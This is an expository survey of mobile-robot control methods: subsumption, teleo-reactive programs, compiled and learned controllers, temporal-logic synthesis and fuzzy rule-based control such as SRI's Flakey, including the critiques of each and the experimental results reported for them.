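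The programmer groups related rules into a behaviour. Rules within a behaviour can share registers, but a behaviour can communicate with another only by sending messages to the other's declared inputs. The language can switch a whole behaviour on or off. A behaviour becomes active when a number called its activation level reaches a threshold, and by default it stays active for two seconds afterwards. This delay prevents rapid switching, much as the hysteresis in Nilsson's conditions does.

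A "whenever" rule looks like a teleo-reactive rule, but once its condition becomes true, it runs its instructions to the end before checking the condition again. If those instructions include another "whenever", the process stays in the inner rule until it reaches an explicit command to leave. Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs don't need this command because they check the conditions of outer rules continuously.

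### The case for subsumption

Brooks's best-known argument is that "the world is its own best model". Unlike Shakey's model, the world is always up to date and contains every detail. Brooks says the difficulty is to sense it "appropriately and often enough".

His main example is Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell programmed to collect empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behaviours sent no messages to each other. One used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can. The arm behaviours had no information about the can, but they monitored the wheels and began searching when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If somebody put a can into the hand, the robot grasped it and retracted the arm as usual, because no part of the program depended on how the can had got there.

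Another advantage is that the robot is complete and working from the first layer onwards. The programmer debugs this layer on the real machine, then leaves it unchanged and adds the next. Brooks found debugging fairly easy because he could see at a glance how the robot was interacting with its surroundings. The controllers also needed little computing hardware. A three-layer program for two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

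Testing a layer before adding the next gives only limited assurance, because the new layer can change the lower layer's effect on the robot without changing its code. After Brooks had tested Allen's *avoid* layer, he added the *wander* layer, which suppressed commands from the Runaway module and replaced them with its own. The earlier tests were still evidence that the halt reflex worked, but they gave little assurance about the new way of steering around obstacles, so the whole robot needed testing again after each addition.

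### Hartley and Pipitone on modularity

In a 1991 engineering critique that Gat quotes at length, Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone considered subsumption's most important problem to be that it is "not sufficiently modular". Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so nobody can design the layers independently, and a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle can require redesigning the whole controller.

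Allen has dependencies of this kind. The Avoid module in the second layer uses the repulsive force that the first layer computes. If an engineer made this force vary with the inverse of distance instead of the inverse square, a far wall would push much harder relative to a near one. Avoid would then need a new balance between repulsion and the desired heading, even though its own code had not changed.

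The Behavior Language partly addresses this problem, since its behaviours hide their registers and accept messages only at declared inputs. This protects a behaviour from changes to another's internal code, but not from changes in the meaning of the messages it receives. In the Allen example, the force would still arrive on the same wire, but with different values.

Brooks also proposed reducing direct communication by letting behaviours "communicate through the world", as Herbert's did. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful only in a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. For instance, a robot's wheels may stop because it has reached a can or because somebody is in its way, and an arm that responds only to stationary wheels can't distinguish the two.

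They also objected to the fixed ranking of the layers. Deciding which of two behaviours is "higher" can be artificial, and sometimes the lower one should win. By 1989, Brooks had already added a third type of connection, the "default", in which the original wire takes precedence over the new one. This lets the programmer reverse the priority at a particular connection, though it makes the term "layer" less informative.

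Gat considers Herbert the limit of what subsumption achieved. He says there is no record of it completing a whole can-retrieval task flawlessly, and that no later subsumption robot matched its abilities. He contrasts it with Tooth and Rocky III, two robots whose upper layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. Tooth, a small robot from 1989, collected foam coffee cups and took them to a light bulb, and Rocky III did a similar job outdoors. Both completed "many dozens of trials without failing".

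The comparison favours layers that cooperate through a defined interface, but it was not controlled. Gat was arguing for a rival design and acknowledges that Herbert's task was much more ambitious, because the robot had to find cans with a laser vision system.

### Kirsh on tasks that need representation

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh was more concerned with how far the approach could go. He accepts in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) that a surprising amount of activity needs no reasoning. For example, people doing a jigsaw puzzle can usually see whether a piece fits, and a correct piece never spoils a later move. In such tasks the immediate situation contains enough information to choose the next action. The robot must be able to perceive the necessary cues from where it is and undo any bad consequences of its actions.

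Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that don't meet these conditions:

- predicting what other agents will do
- responding to things beyond the range of the senses, including future dangers
- using advice or a recipe that somebody has stated from a general point of view
- solving problems, such as how much paper is needed to wrap a parcel
- creative activity, such as much of language, that no immediate stimulus determines

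Making tea for guests requires the right number of cups even if the guests are in another room. Kirsh argues that activities like this depend on concepts, by which he means representations that an agent can combine and apply to new cases.

He makes a related argument about generalization. If a robot recognizes a Coke can by a streak of red and a shiny circular surface, nothing in that controller will help it pick up a coffee cup, and the designer may have to add another layer for cups. A representation of shape or graspable surfaces would show what the two objects have in common.

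Kirsh also doubts that a robot can recover well from failure by falling back on a simpler behaviour. The same failure may need different remedies in different situations, and the robot can't choose among them without some understanding of why its first action failed. This doubt applies to Allen, which responds to every kind of stoppage by searching for a new corridor.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks replies to the general complaint that his robots "can't do X". He says that nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, and that his approach should also be allowed to progress step by step. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't address Kirsh's claim that certain steps require concepts.

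A better reply is that subsumption does not exclude representation. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, which came after Kirsh finished revising his paper in January 1988, built a map from behaviours that each stood for a landmark. *Planning in Subsumption Architectures* (Chalfant, 1994) gave each behaviour a predictor with a partial model of the world, so the robot could test plans on predicted sensor readings. Both extended what the architecture could do, but they did so by adding the kind of internal model that Kirsh had said would be necessary.

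By 1990 Brooks was fairly cautious about the method's limits. He listed as unsolved the problems of getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate and of combining sensor data from several sources when a task requires it. He also wrote that the designer had to expect, "without hard proofs", that useful behaviour would emerge from the interaction of modules. In a separate paper on the remaining challenges, he acknowledged criticism that the new approaches lacked adequate theoretical justification.

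### Subsumption compared with teleo-reactive programs

Nilsson, who spent a sabbatical with Brooks at MIT, found it "relatively straightforward" to translate examples of subsumption programs into teleo-reactive ones. A rough translation of Allen, leaving out the search for corridors, could look like this:

```
moving forward and something is dead ahead → halt
corridor chosen but not yet reached        → steer(corridor heading)
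wander heading chosen                      → steer(wander heading)
repulsive force is large                   → move away
T                                          → nil
```

Here *steer* adds the repulsive forces to the desired heading, as Avoid does. Priorities are easier to find in the list than in a wiring diagram. The halt reflex is at the top of the list even though it belongs to the lowest layer, which supports Hartley and Pipitone's point about ranking.

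The translated program has the form of a teleo-reactive program but lacks the regression property. Moving away from an obstacle is not meant to make any higher condition true, and there is no final goal at the top. Nilsson's argument that a universal program reaches its goal therefore doesn't apply. This matters little for a robot whose job is to wander, but more for one that has to fetch something.

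Translating teleo-reactive programs into the Behavior Language can be harder. The Behavior Language compiler fixes all the wires in a program, and according to the manual, a wire's destination cannot depend on a value computed later. Nilsson's *amble* therefore has no direct equivalent, because it creates copies of itself while the robot is moving.

### Behaviour-based code in products

Brooks later helped to found iRobot (Govers, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence for Robotics*). The company became known for its Roomba vacuum cleaners, and its patents explicitly describe behaviour-based control. iRobot's *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* describes a robot that covers a floor by switching between modes, such as following an obstacle's edge, bouncing off obstacles in random directions, and spiralling over one spot. "Escape behaviours" help it cover the whole area.

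In the claims of a patent application with the same title, each of the robot's behaviours has enabling conditions, and an arbiter passes on the motor commands of the highest-priority behaviour whose conditions hold.

This design is simpler than the subsumption of 1986. The behaviours compete only for control of the motors and need not interfere with each other's internal signals, which avoids much of Hartley and Pipitone's main objection. The design is also close to an ordered list of rules, though without Nilsson's requirement that each action lead towards a goal. Another patent for a floor-covering robot, *Navigating Autonomous Coverage Robots*, adds behaviours that become available only after another has finished, so the robot's next action can depend on what it has just done as well as on its sensors.

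Joseph Jones is one of the four inventors listed on another iRobot patent, *Autonomous floor-cleaning robot* (Jones, Mack and colleagues, 2014). He also wrote a textbook, *Robot Programming* (2004). An MIT lecture (2005) takes from it a similar design for a robot that finds pucks and pushes them to a light. The robot's behaviours include cruising, avoiding obstacles, heading for the light and escaping after a collision, and a single arbiter connects them to the motors.

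Patents show that iRobot considered this design worth protecting for cleaning robots, but they don't show how much of the code in any particular product followed it. Vacuuming also suits the method unusually well, because a robot that takes a poor route can cover the same floor again. Most of its mistakes are easy to undo, which is one of Kirsh's conditions for doing without a world model.

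## Controllers compiled from goals or learned from examples

Brooks, Nilsson and iRobot's engineers themselves decided what the robot should do in each situation. Other researchers wanted people to state what the robot should achieve and have a program write the rules. Some used a compiler or planner to derive the rules from a description of the goal and the available actions, and others used a learning program to derive them from examples.

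### GAPPS

Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, argued that a robot rarely has time to plan once it is running. In her language, GAPPS, a compiler does the reasoning before the robot starts. The programmer writes a top-level goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and the compiler turns them into a digital circuit.

A goal can be do(a), which means performing action a; ach(p), which means making p true; or maint(p), which means keeping p true. One of Kaelbling's reduction rules concerns getting to a place. If the robot is not facing the place, the goal reduces to facing it, and otherwise to moving towards it. Suppose that further rules reduce these two goals to wheel speeds. For the goal of being at a door, the compiler would then produce something like this:

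```
not facing the door → left wheel -100, right wheel 100
facing the door     → left wheel 200, right wheel 200
```

The result looks like a teleo-reactive program, and Nilsson describes a set of GAPPS rules as an implicit specification of one. But in GAPPS any action whose condition is true is supposed to be acceptable, so the order of the conditions doesn't matter, and the compiler picks an arbitrary one.

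Combining goals is harder. A robot can talk while it drives, because the program for talking leaves the wheel speeds blank and the compiler can merge the two programs. If two programs both set the wheel speeds, the circuit acts only when their commands match, unless the programmer supplies a way to merge them, such as averaging. Kaelbling's example is a robot that must fetch a hammer and a saw from different rooms. The programs for the two tools would almost certainly conflict, so the programmer has to write another rule that tells the robot to get the closer tool first and hold on to it while getting the other.

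The programmer can also rank goals. One of Kaelbling's examples is a robot that must avoid crashing, move a block to another room, and avoid bothering people, in that order of priority. Normally it pushes the block. If the block is in a corner and the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, the robot drops the least important goal and asks somebody to move the block. The compiler computes these choices in advance, so the running robot only checks which condition is true.

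Kaelbling proved that whenever a condition in the compiled program is true, its action "leads to" the goal, given the programmer's rules. For a goal of achievement, however, the action only has to be consistent with the goal eventually becoming true. A program could meet this definition without ever moving, because standing still in a corridor is consistent with reaching the office later. Kaelbling acknowledged this weakness but found no good way to define progress for all domains. Nilsson's regression property does require progress, but the programmer has to establish it for every rule.

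She found GAPPS very useful for writing navigation programs for SRI's mobile robot, but reports no trials.

### What a signal in the circuit means

The conditions in such a program are signals inside a machine, and the designer needs to know what they indicate about the world. Kaelbling and Rosenschein address this need in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* with "situated automata" theory, in which a variable x carries the information that p if p is true in every possible state of the world where x has its present value.

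For instance, a one-bit register might be 1 when the sensors detect an open door. If a glass panel can also set it to 1, that value carries only the information that there is an open door or a glass panel ahead. A designer who applies the definition strictly will find this ambiguity if the list of possible world states includes glass panels.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein divided the controller into a perception component, which contains all the memory, and an action component, which has none. GAPPS produces only the action component. The perception component can do any amount of computation that fits within a fixed time limit.

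### Universal plans and Ginsberg's objection

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) describes a planner that receives a goal and descriptions of the available actions, but no starting state. Without a starting state, the planner can't produce a single fixed sequence of steps, so it produces a plan that prescribes a reaction to every anticipated situation. In one example, a baby knocks over the robot's blocks, and the plan already contains a response.

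Kaelbling thought the idea interesting but the plans too large for practical domains. In 1989 Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, turned this complaint into a counting argument. In its simplest form, with only one action to perform or not perform, it runs as follows:

1. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can distinguish 2ⁿ situations. With 30 sensors, that is 1,073,741,824.
2. A universal plan says "act" or "don't act" in each situation, so the number of different plans is 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ.
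3. A circuit stores the plan. It has g gates, each with two inputs and one of 16 types. Each gate input, and the circuit's output, can connect to any of g + n signals. There are therefore at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1) circuits.
4. There must be at least as many circuits as plans, so g has to grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ.

Solving for g gives about 60 gates for 10 sensors, 31,000 for 20, 20 million for 30, and 10 quadrillion for 60. Faster computers can therefore handle only a few more sensors.

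The argument assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur and that the plan is typical of all possible plans. Ginsberg recognized that a particular plan might be much smaller, especially if the sensors reported something close to "take action 1 now". He thought that Kaelbling and Rosenschein's perception component allowed this, because it could do the planning itself. He also did not object to storing responses to likely contingencies, as long as the robot could reason about the others when they arose.

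### The replies

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that real tasks are not typical in this sense. The same count would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision works because images have structure, and he expected the relation between perception and action to have structure too.

Ginsberg had proposed stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" as a test case. The blocks can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways. Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but Ginsberg was unimpressed because it relied on special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next.

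Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, using a decision circuit of only 152 gates. Blockhead places and moves a few markers on the image. To uncover a block, it moves a marker to the top of the pile, puts the top block on the table, and repeats until the block is clear, so it never needs to identify the blocks in the way.

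The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which finds the blocks and moves the markers. That system read the simulator's data directly instead of processing images. Blockhead therefore shows that the decisions can be simple when perception supplies the right information, which Ginsberg had already conceded. Blockhead is still a better answer than Nilsson's special sensors, because its marker operations could serve many other tasks.

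Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended universal plans as a way to save time by using more memory. Such a plan stores a reaction rule for each class of situations that share the relevant conditions, so its size depends on how many classes the task requires. With 30 binary features, a rule that tests only two of them covers about 268 million situations.

Variables reduce the size of a plan further. In Nilsson's *goto*, for example, the same three rules work for every destination. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, measured this benefit in a world of N blocks. Such a world has roughly Nᴺ states, but his universal plans grew only as N³. Going from 5 blocks to 10 multiplies the number of states by about 3 million but the size of the plan by 8.

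These replies are convincing for block-stacking and driving to a location, where most details are irrelevant to the next action. They are less convincing for Ginsberg's version of the baby example. If the baby keeps moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice depends on where the baby is and even whose baby it is. Ginsberg's objection was always to plans that specify an action for every situation, which *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes from stores of earlier planning results that cover only some situations.

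### Growing a program when the robot needs it

A robot can extend its program as it runs, instead of planning everything or nothing. Nilsson proposed doing this with teleo-reactive trees. A planner that works backwards from a goal already produces such a tree, in which the goal is the root and each node below it is the condition under which some action would achieve the node above.

Suppose the goal is to be in the office, which has one door to the corridor and another to the laboratory. The tree has a branch for each door. Of the nodes whose conditions are true, the robot selects the one closest to the goal, or the one with the lowest estimated cost, and performs its action. If somebody carries the robot from the corridor into the laboratory, it continues along the other branch.

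If the robot is in the car park and no node is true, the planner resumes its search and adds nodes until one is. The software can also count how often each node is true and delete branches the robot never uses. Over time, the tree fits the situations the robot meets without anyone having to list them beforehand.

Scott Benson and Nilsson built a system of this kind, but its trees soon became too large to evaluate continuously. The method also depends on correct descriptions of the actions. If a description wrongly lists an open door as the result of pushing the door, the tree will contain a branch on which the robot pushes forever.

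### Why short lists of rules are learnable

Nilsson also noticed that a teleo-reactive program is almost the same as a decision list, which Ronald Rivest studied in 1987. A k-decision list is an ordered list of rules in which each condition joins at most k yes-or-no features with "and", and each rule outputs "true" or "false". As in Nilsson's programs, the first rule whose condition holds determines the output.

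Rivest proved that such lists are learnable from examples in polynomial time. His method is simple:

1. Look for a condition that is true of at least one remaining example and for which all matching examples have the same label.
2. Add that condition and label to the end of the list.
3. Remove the matching examples and repeat until none are left.

If some k-decision list fits all the examples, the method can always find a usable rule while examples remain. One such rule is the first in that list that matches any remaining example. No earlier rule matches any of the remaining examples, so all those that match this one must have its label.

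The saving is large because k limits the number of conditions. With 30 features and k = 2, there are 1,801 possible conditions, including "always true", compared with over a billion possible situations. A robot needs more than two outputs, but Nilsson pointed out that several lists can encode them. Three lists, each giving one binary digit, are enough for eight actions.

The proof assumes that a short list can describe the right behaviour and that later situations come from the same distribution as the examples. The second assumption can fail for robots, because a robot that makes a mistake may end up in a situation its teacher never encountered, where its next decision is less likely to be correct.

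### Langley and Choi's experiment

Decision lists have no subroutines. In *Learning Recursive Control Programs from Problem Solving*, Langley and Choi (2006) wanted a machine to learn programs that call themselves and other programs. Their "teleoreactive logic programs" consist of concepts, which describe situations, and skills, which achieve them.

The ICARUS system uses its existing skills where it can. When none applies, it searches backwards from the goal for a solution, carries it out, and learns a new skill from each subgoal it achieved.

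Suppose block C is on B, B is on A, and the goal is to clear A. The search finds three steps: lift C off B, put C on the table, and lift B off A. From this one solution, the system learns to clear a block by making the block above it ready to lift and then lifting that block. It also learns to make a block ready to lift by clearing it and emptying the hand. The rule for clearing a block now refers to itself, so the program works for a stack of any height.

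Langley and Choi tested this in a simulated blocks world. They supplied nine concepts, four basic skills (such as picking up a block), and a concept for each of four types of goal. They then gave the system ten random problems with 5 blocks, ten with 10, and so on up to 30. It had five attempts at each problem, with at most 50 decision cycles per attempt. They ran the series 200 times, varying the order of the problems within each level, and compared the system with the same system with learning switched off.

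| Blocks | Cycles, learning | Cycles, no learning | CPU seconds, learning | CPU seconds, no learning | Solved, learning | Solved, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.3 | 52.5 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 13.6 | 85.2 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 99.7% | 85.7% |
| 20 | 9.8 | 92.1 | 16.1 | 149.1 | 99.7% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 11.7 | 95.9 | 40.9 | 344.5 | 99.5% | 82.6% |

With learning, the number of cycles fell even though the problems became larger, which is good evidence that the learned programs extend to larger problems of the same four types. Computing time still rose tenfold because the system had to match its concepts against more blocks in every cycle. Nothing in this world moved by itself, so the experiment did not test recovery from disturbances.

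Results in other domains were less uniform. In the card game FreeCell, the system solved about 80% of the 24-card problems with learning and about 50% without. In a driving simulator, it learned to make a right turn, and the program also appeared to work on streets with more lanes. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the learned skills succeeded only about half the time because they sometimes moved the smallest disk to the wrong peg.

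That failure is compatible with Langley and Choi's guarantee. They argue that a learned skill achieves its goal if it runs to completion, assuming accurate descriptions of the basic skills and no outside interference, but they do not guarantee that it will finish.

### Learning from a human driver

Blanca Vargas and Eduardo Morales collected examples by having a person steer a robot through a navigation task while software recorded the robot's sensor readings and commands. The software translated the readings into landmarks, such as corners and walls, and inferred rules for when to take each action. These rules formed simple programs. A second learning step looked for recurring sequences of these programs and combined them into larger ones.

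The resulting teleo-reactive programs were tested in unfamiliar surroundings, both in simulation and on a service robot called Markovito. Translating the readings into landmarks makes this transfer plausible, because a rule about a corner can apply in another building, while a rule about 32 particular distances probably can't.

### Synthesis from temporal logic

By 2009 Hadas Kress-Gazit and colleagues could generate a controller from a much more precise statement of the task. They used linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. For example, □◇p means that p is true infinitely often.

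Their specifications have the form

φₑ → φₛ,

where φₑ describes what the designer assumes about the environment and φₛ what the robot must do. Each side has three parts. For a robot that patrols two rooms with a door between them, they might be:

| Part | Assumed of the environment | Required of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The door is closed | It is in room 1 |
| Always | The door doesn't close while the robot is in the doorway | It never enters the doorway while the door is closed |
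| Again and again | The door is open | It visits room 1, and it visits room 2 |

The synthesis algorithm treats the task as a game. At each step the environment chooses the sensor readings, within the assumptions, and the robot chooses its response. If the robot has a strategy that meets the requirements whatever the environment does, the algorithm outputs it as a finite-state machine. In this example, the robot would wait at the door until it opens, go through, and later do the same in the other direction. If no such strategy exists, the algorithm reports that the specification cannot be satisfied.

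Restricting specifications to this form makes synthesis much faster than for temporal logic in general. The running time grows at worst with the cube of the number of states. But 30 yes-or-no propositions can produce over a billion states, so the exponential growth Ginsberg described limits this method too.

The finite-state machine only chooses which region to enter next. Separate feedback controllers drive the robot between neighbouring regions of a known map. The proof therefore holds for the robot's motion only if the map is right, the robot can determine its position, and these controllers work.

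The designer's assumptions matter just as much, because "φₑ implies φₛ" is true whenever φₑ is false. If somebody locks the door permanently, the robot can wait in front of it forever without violating the specification. If the door closes while the robot is in the doorway, the proof no longer applies to what the robot does next.

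## Fuzzy rule-based control

The controllers described so far test conditions that are either true or false. Under the rule "if anything is closer than 80 centimetres, turn 40°", a robot turns sharply for an obstacle at 79 centimetres and ignores one at 81, although its sonar may not be accurate enough to tell them apart. The condition of a fuzzy rule can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, so the robot's response can grow gradually as the obstacle gets closer.

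### From words to a motor command

The designer chooses a few words, called linguistic labels, to describe a measured quantity, such as "near" and "far" for the distance to the nearest obstacle. A membership function gives each label an exact meaning by assigning to every distance the degree to which the label applies.

Suppose "near" has degree 1 up to 0.5 metres and then falls in a straight line to 0 at 1.25 metres. An obstacle at 0.8 metres is near to degree (1.25 − 0.8)/0.75 = 0.6. If the designer defines "far" as "not near", the same obstacle is far to degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. These degrees express how well each word fits the measured distance, not the probability that the obstacle is near or far.

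The controller has two rules:

```
obstacle is near → turn 40°
obstacle is far  → turn 0°
```

A rule's strength is the degree to which its condition holds. Both rules apply here, so the controller averages their outputs, weighted by strength:

(0.6 × 40° + 0.4 × 0°) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 24°

At 0.79 metres the result would be about 24.5°, so a sonar error of one centimetre changes the turn by only half a degree.

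A condition can also combine several labels. Usually "and" takes the lower of two degrees, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. If one obstacle is near on the left to degree 0.7 and another is near on the right to degree 0.2, then "near on the left and not near on the right" holds to degree 0.7, the lower of 0.7 and 0.8.

### Conclusions in words and in formulas

The rules above output numbers, but in the fuzzy rules Ebrahim Mamdani used to control a small steam engine in the 1970s, the output is also a fuzzy label. A robot rule of this kind is "if the right side is close and the left side is far, turn sharply left", where "sharply left" has a membership function over turning angles.

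The last step, defuzzification, combines the rules' outputs into a single angle. Suppose the label "sharp turn" is a triangle centred on 40° and "straight on" is a triangle centred on 0°, each falling to zero 20° from its peak. If their strengths are 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, the controller cuts the triangles off at those heights and finds the centre of gravity of the resulting shape, which is at 22.7°.

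In 1985 Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno proposed rules that end in formulas. One such rule might be "if the obstacle is near, turn (80 − 50d)°", where d is the distance in metres. At 0.8 metres the formula gives 40°, so the controller again turns the robot 24°. At 0.5 metres it gives 55°. A fixed number, as in the first example, is the simplest kind of formula.

Mamdani's rules are easier to read than Takagi-Sugeno rules. A driver can judge whether "turn sharply left" is sensible, but would have trouble saying whether 50 is the right coefficient in a formula. Takagi-Sugeno rules make the exact output easier to calculate, because this takes only the formulas and a weighted average.

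### Flakey

SRI's Flakey was a wheeled robot about a metre high with 12 sonar sensors. *A Fuzzy Controller For Flakey, An Autonomous Mobile Robot* (Saffiotti, Ruspini and Konolige, 1993) describes a controller meant to let the robot pursue a goal and react to unexpected obstacles in one smooth movement. The controller checked all its rules ten times a second and merged their outputs. *CARMEL vs. Flakey* (Congdon, Huber and colleagues, 1993) gives an example in which "turn left 10 degrees" at strength 0.6 and "turn right 4 degrees" at strength 0.3 became a left turn of about 5 degrees.

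The programmers grouped the rules into behaviours, as Brooks did, but a Flakey behaviour did more than output a single command. It gave every possible command a score between 0 and 1 for how desirable that command was for the behaviour's own goal. Saffiotti (1997), in *The uses of fuzzy logic in autonomous robot navigation*, explains why the extra information matters. Suppose a robot is following a path and there is a box in the way. The two behaviours might score three possible commands like this:

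| | Left 30° | Straight on | Right 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Follow the path | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

If each behaviour supplied only its highest-scoring command, the controller would average "left 30°" and "straight on" and turn the robot 15° left, perhaps into the corner of the box. The full scores show that turning right is acceptable for both goals.

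Context rules determine how much each behaviour counts. For driving to a target, there could be two:

```
obstacle is close     → Avoid-Obstacle
obstacle is not close → Go-To-Target
```

If "an obstacle is close" is true to degree 0.8, avoidance has a weight of 0.8 and the target a weight of 0.2. If the avoidance rules give a turn of 30° right and the target is 10° to the left, a simple weighted average gives 22° right. The target therefore still affects the robot's heading while it avoids the obstacle. Saffiotti calls this context-dependent blending. *The Saphira Architecture for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Konolige and Myers, 1996) describes a version that also gives each behaviour a fixed priority, with avoiding collisions above following a wall.

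A set of context rules can also serve as a whole plan. In one of Saffiotti's examples, a robot reaches a room by following the first corridor while it is in that corridor, following the second while it is in that one, and crossing the doorway when it is close to the door. The plan works from anywhere in either corridor, much like a teleo-reactive tree. An ordinary planner can generate the rules by working backwards from the goal.

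Unlike Brooks, SRI's team relied heavily on an internal model. Flakey's software kept a map of the robot's immediate surroundings and added objects such as corridor walls to the map. The robot could then continue along a corridor past an open doorway, where its side sonars detected no wall.

### Flakey's trials

Flakey's best-documented test was a robot competition in San Jose in July 1992, held in an arena about 21 metres across. The University of Michigan's CARMEL won, and Congdon and colleagues, who came from both teams, compare the two robots. CARMEL built a histogram of the obstacles around it and steered towards a gap, without using fuzzy rules.

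| Task | Flakey | CARMEL |
|---|---|---|
| Roam among boxes and people | Second place; hit nothing, at 20 cm per second | Third place; touched two obstacles and grazed a judge, at 30 cm per second |
| Find and visit ten poles in 20 minutes | Third place; eight poles | First place; all ten in under 10 minutes |
| Visit three chosen poles and return | Fourth place; about 11 minutes | First place; about 3 minutes |

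The first task tested the fuzzy rules most directly. The judges tried to surprise and trap the robots, and one judge lay down in front of Flakey. The result is good evidence that the rules avoided obstacles reliably at low speed, but Flakey was moving a third more slowly than CARMEL. The team had to limit Flakey's speed because its sonars had blind spots on the diagonals. Smooth motion did not require fuzzy rules, since Congdon and colleagues judged CARMEL's movement to be even smoother.

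The later tasks depended more on other parts of the robots. CARMEL's camera could identify poles from a distance, whereas Flakey had to approach them and find its way by following the arena's walls.

Flakey also worked outside the arena. Saffiotti, Helft and colleagues report in *A Fuzzy Controller for Flakey, the Robot* that it planned and carried out navigation tasks in an unmodified office during normal working hours, but they don't say how many runs it made. In 1994 the SRI team had six weeks to prepare it for a television programme. The presenter, Alan Alda, led it through several corridors and doorways, and it had only minor trouble finding him again after losing sight of him. In its most complicated delivery, Flakey went to a woman's office, found that she was out, asked a colleague where she was, went to her, collected a report and brought it back. A separate program chose the sequence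 of behaviours, so this success was not due to the fuzzy rules alone.

### The case for fuzzy rules

Fuzzy rules are attractive mainly because they can turn an expert's description of a skill into code almost directly. This is useful when people know how to drive but have no good mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. In 1985 Sugeno and Nishida built a model car that followed a track between two walls, using rules they derived from watching a human driver. The program was small enough to run on an 8080, an early microprocessor.

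Such rules also seem quick to write. In less than a month, the SRI team wrote and debugged half a dozen complex movement routines for Flakey to use in the competition, though they started from code they had already developed for office navigation.

An expert who says "slow down when you get close" has not specified whether "close" means 40 centimetres or 90. Flakey's designers found that the most critical part of building the controller was tuning the membership functions that define such terms, which they did mainly by experiment.

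The other advantage is smoothness. Similar sensor readings produce similar commands, so a small sensor error changes the command only slightly. Large errors can still mislead the robot. If the sonar misses a wall, the wall's degree of nearness may drop from 0.9 to 0, and the robot will act as if no wall were near. Sugeno and Nishida's car moved at only 1.7 centimetres per second and, by their own account, coped poorly with sensor errors. Later versions were faster but no more tolerant of these errors.

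Saffiotti, who worked on Flakey and generally favours fuzzy control, acknowledges that without a mathematical model the designer can usually offer no assurance except testing.

### When averaging steers into the obstacle

Suppose a box stands directly ahead, and the robot could pass it on either side. One rule outputs a 40° left turn and another a 40° right turn, with equal strength. Their average is 0°, so the robot drives straight into the box.

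To remedy this, some researchers changed the defuzzification step so that it could not choose a command between two good ones. François Pin and Yutaka Watanabe required the designer to state which behaviour dominates in each possible conflict. Another group's controller let the conflict occur but reported it to a higher-level program, which had to resolve it.

The SRI team thought that designers should prevent such conflicts when writing the rules. Konolige and Myers tried to ensure that rules with opposite conclusions never applied in the same situation. In simplified form, their rules for avoiding obstacles are:

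```
front left blocked and front right not blocked → turn right
front right blocked and front left not blocked → turn left
front left blocked or front right blocked      → slow down
```

If both sides are completely blocked, neither turning rule applies. But fuzzy conditions that look like opposites can both be partly true. If both sides are blocked to degree 0.5, both turning rules have a strength of 0.5 and cancel out, so the robot slows down but continues straight ahead.

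Context-dependent blending can resolve this because the other behaviours remain partly active. If the robot is also following a corridor, that behaviour will normally favour one side, and even a small preference breaks an exact tie. The method fails when no other goal distinguishes the two sides. In the earlier table, if following the path scored left and right equally at 0.8, the combined scores would have two equal peaks, and their centre of gravity would again be straight ahead.

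Flakey's 1992 software handled such cases more crudely. If the robot was continually unable to go forward, it rotated 90° and tried again. Saffiotti accepted that nobody had a general method for telling when two different commands call for a compromise and when they call for a choice between them. He thought a solution would require combining local rules with reasoning about the whole task.

### Fuzzy teleo-reactive programs

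A teleo-reactive program avoids this kind of averaging because it acts only on the first rule whose condition is true. If that rule is for turning left, the robot turns left, whatever the later rules are. Rule order therefore settles every conflict in a teleo-reactive program, but it has no effect on the weighted average of fuzzy rules.

A fixed rule order can still produce poor behaviour. Morales Illán describes a teleo-reactive program that turns right if there is an obstacle on the left, and otherwise turns left if there is one on the right. With obstacles on both sides, the first rule turns the robot towards the obstacle on the right. Once the left obstacle is out of view, the second rule turns the robot back, and the robot may keep switching between the two rules. Nilsson's hysteresis would reduce rapid switching at a threshold, but it would not get the robot out.

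In 1997 Edward Katz extended teleo-reactive programs with fuzzy logic. Once conditions can be partly true, "the first true condition" no longer has an obvious meaning. One way to keep the order of the rules is to use the requirement, implicit in Nilsson's programs, that all earlier conditions are false. The strength of rule i then becomes

min(Kᵢ, 1 − K₁, 1 − K₂, …, 1 − Kᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the robot in Nilsson's *goto* program has not reached its goal and its heading is correct to degree 0.7. "Move" then has a strength of 0.7 and "rotate" 0.3. If the controller sets the driving and turning speeds in proportion to these strengths, the robot curves towards its goal, whereas the original program would make it stop and turn.

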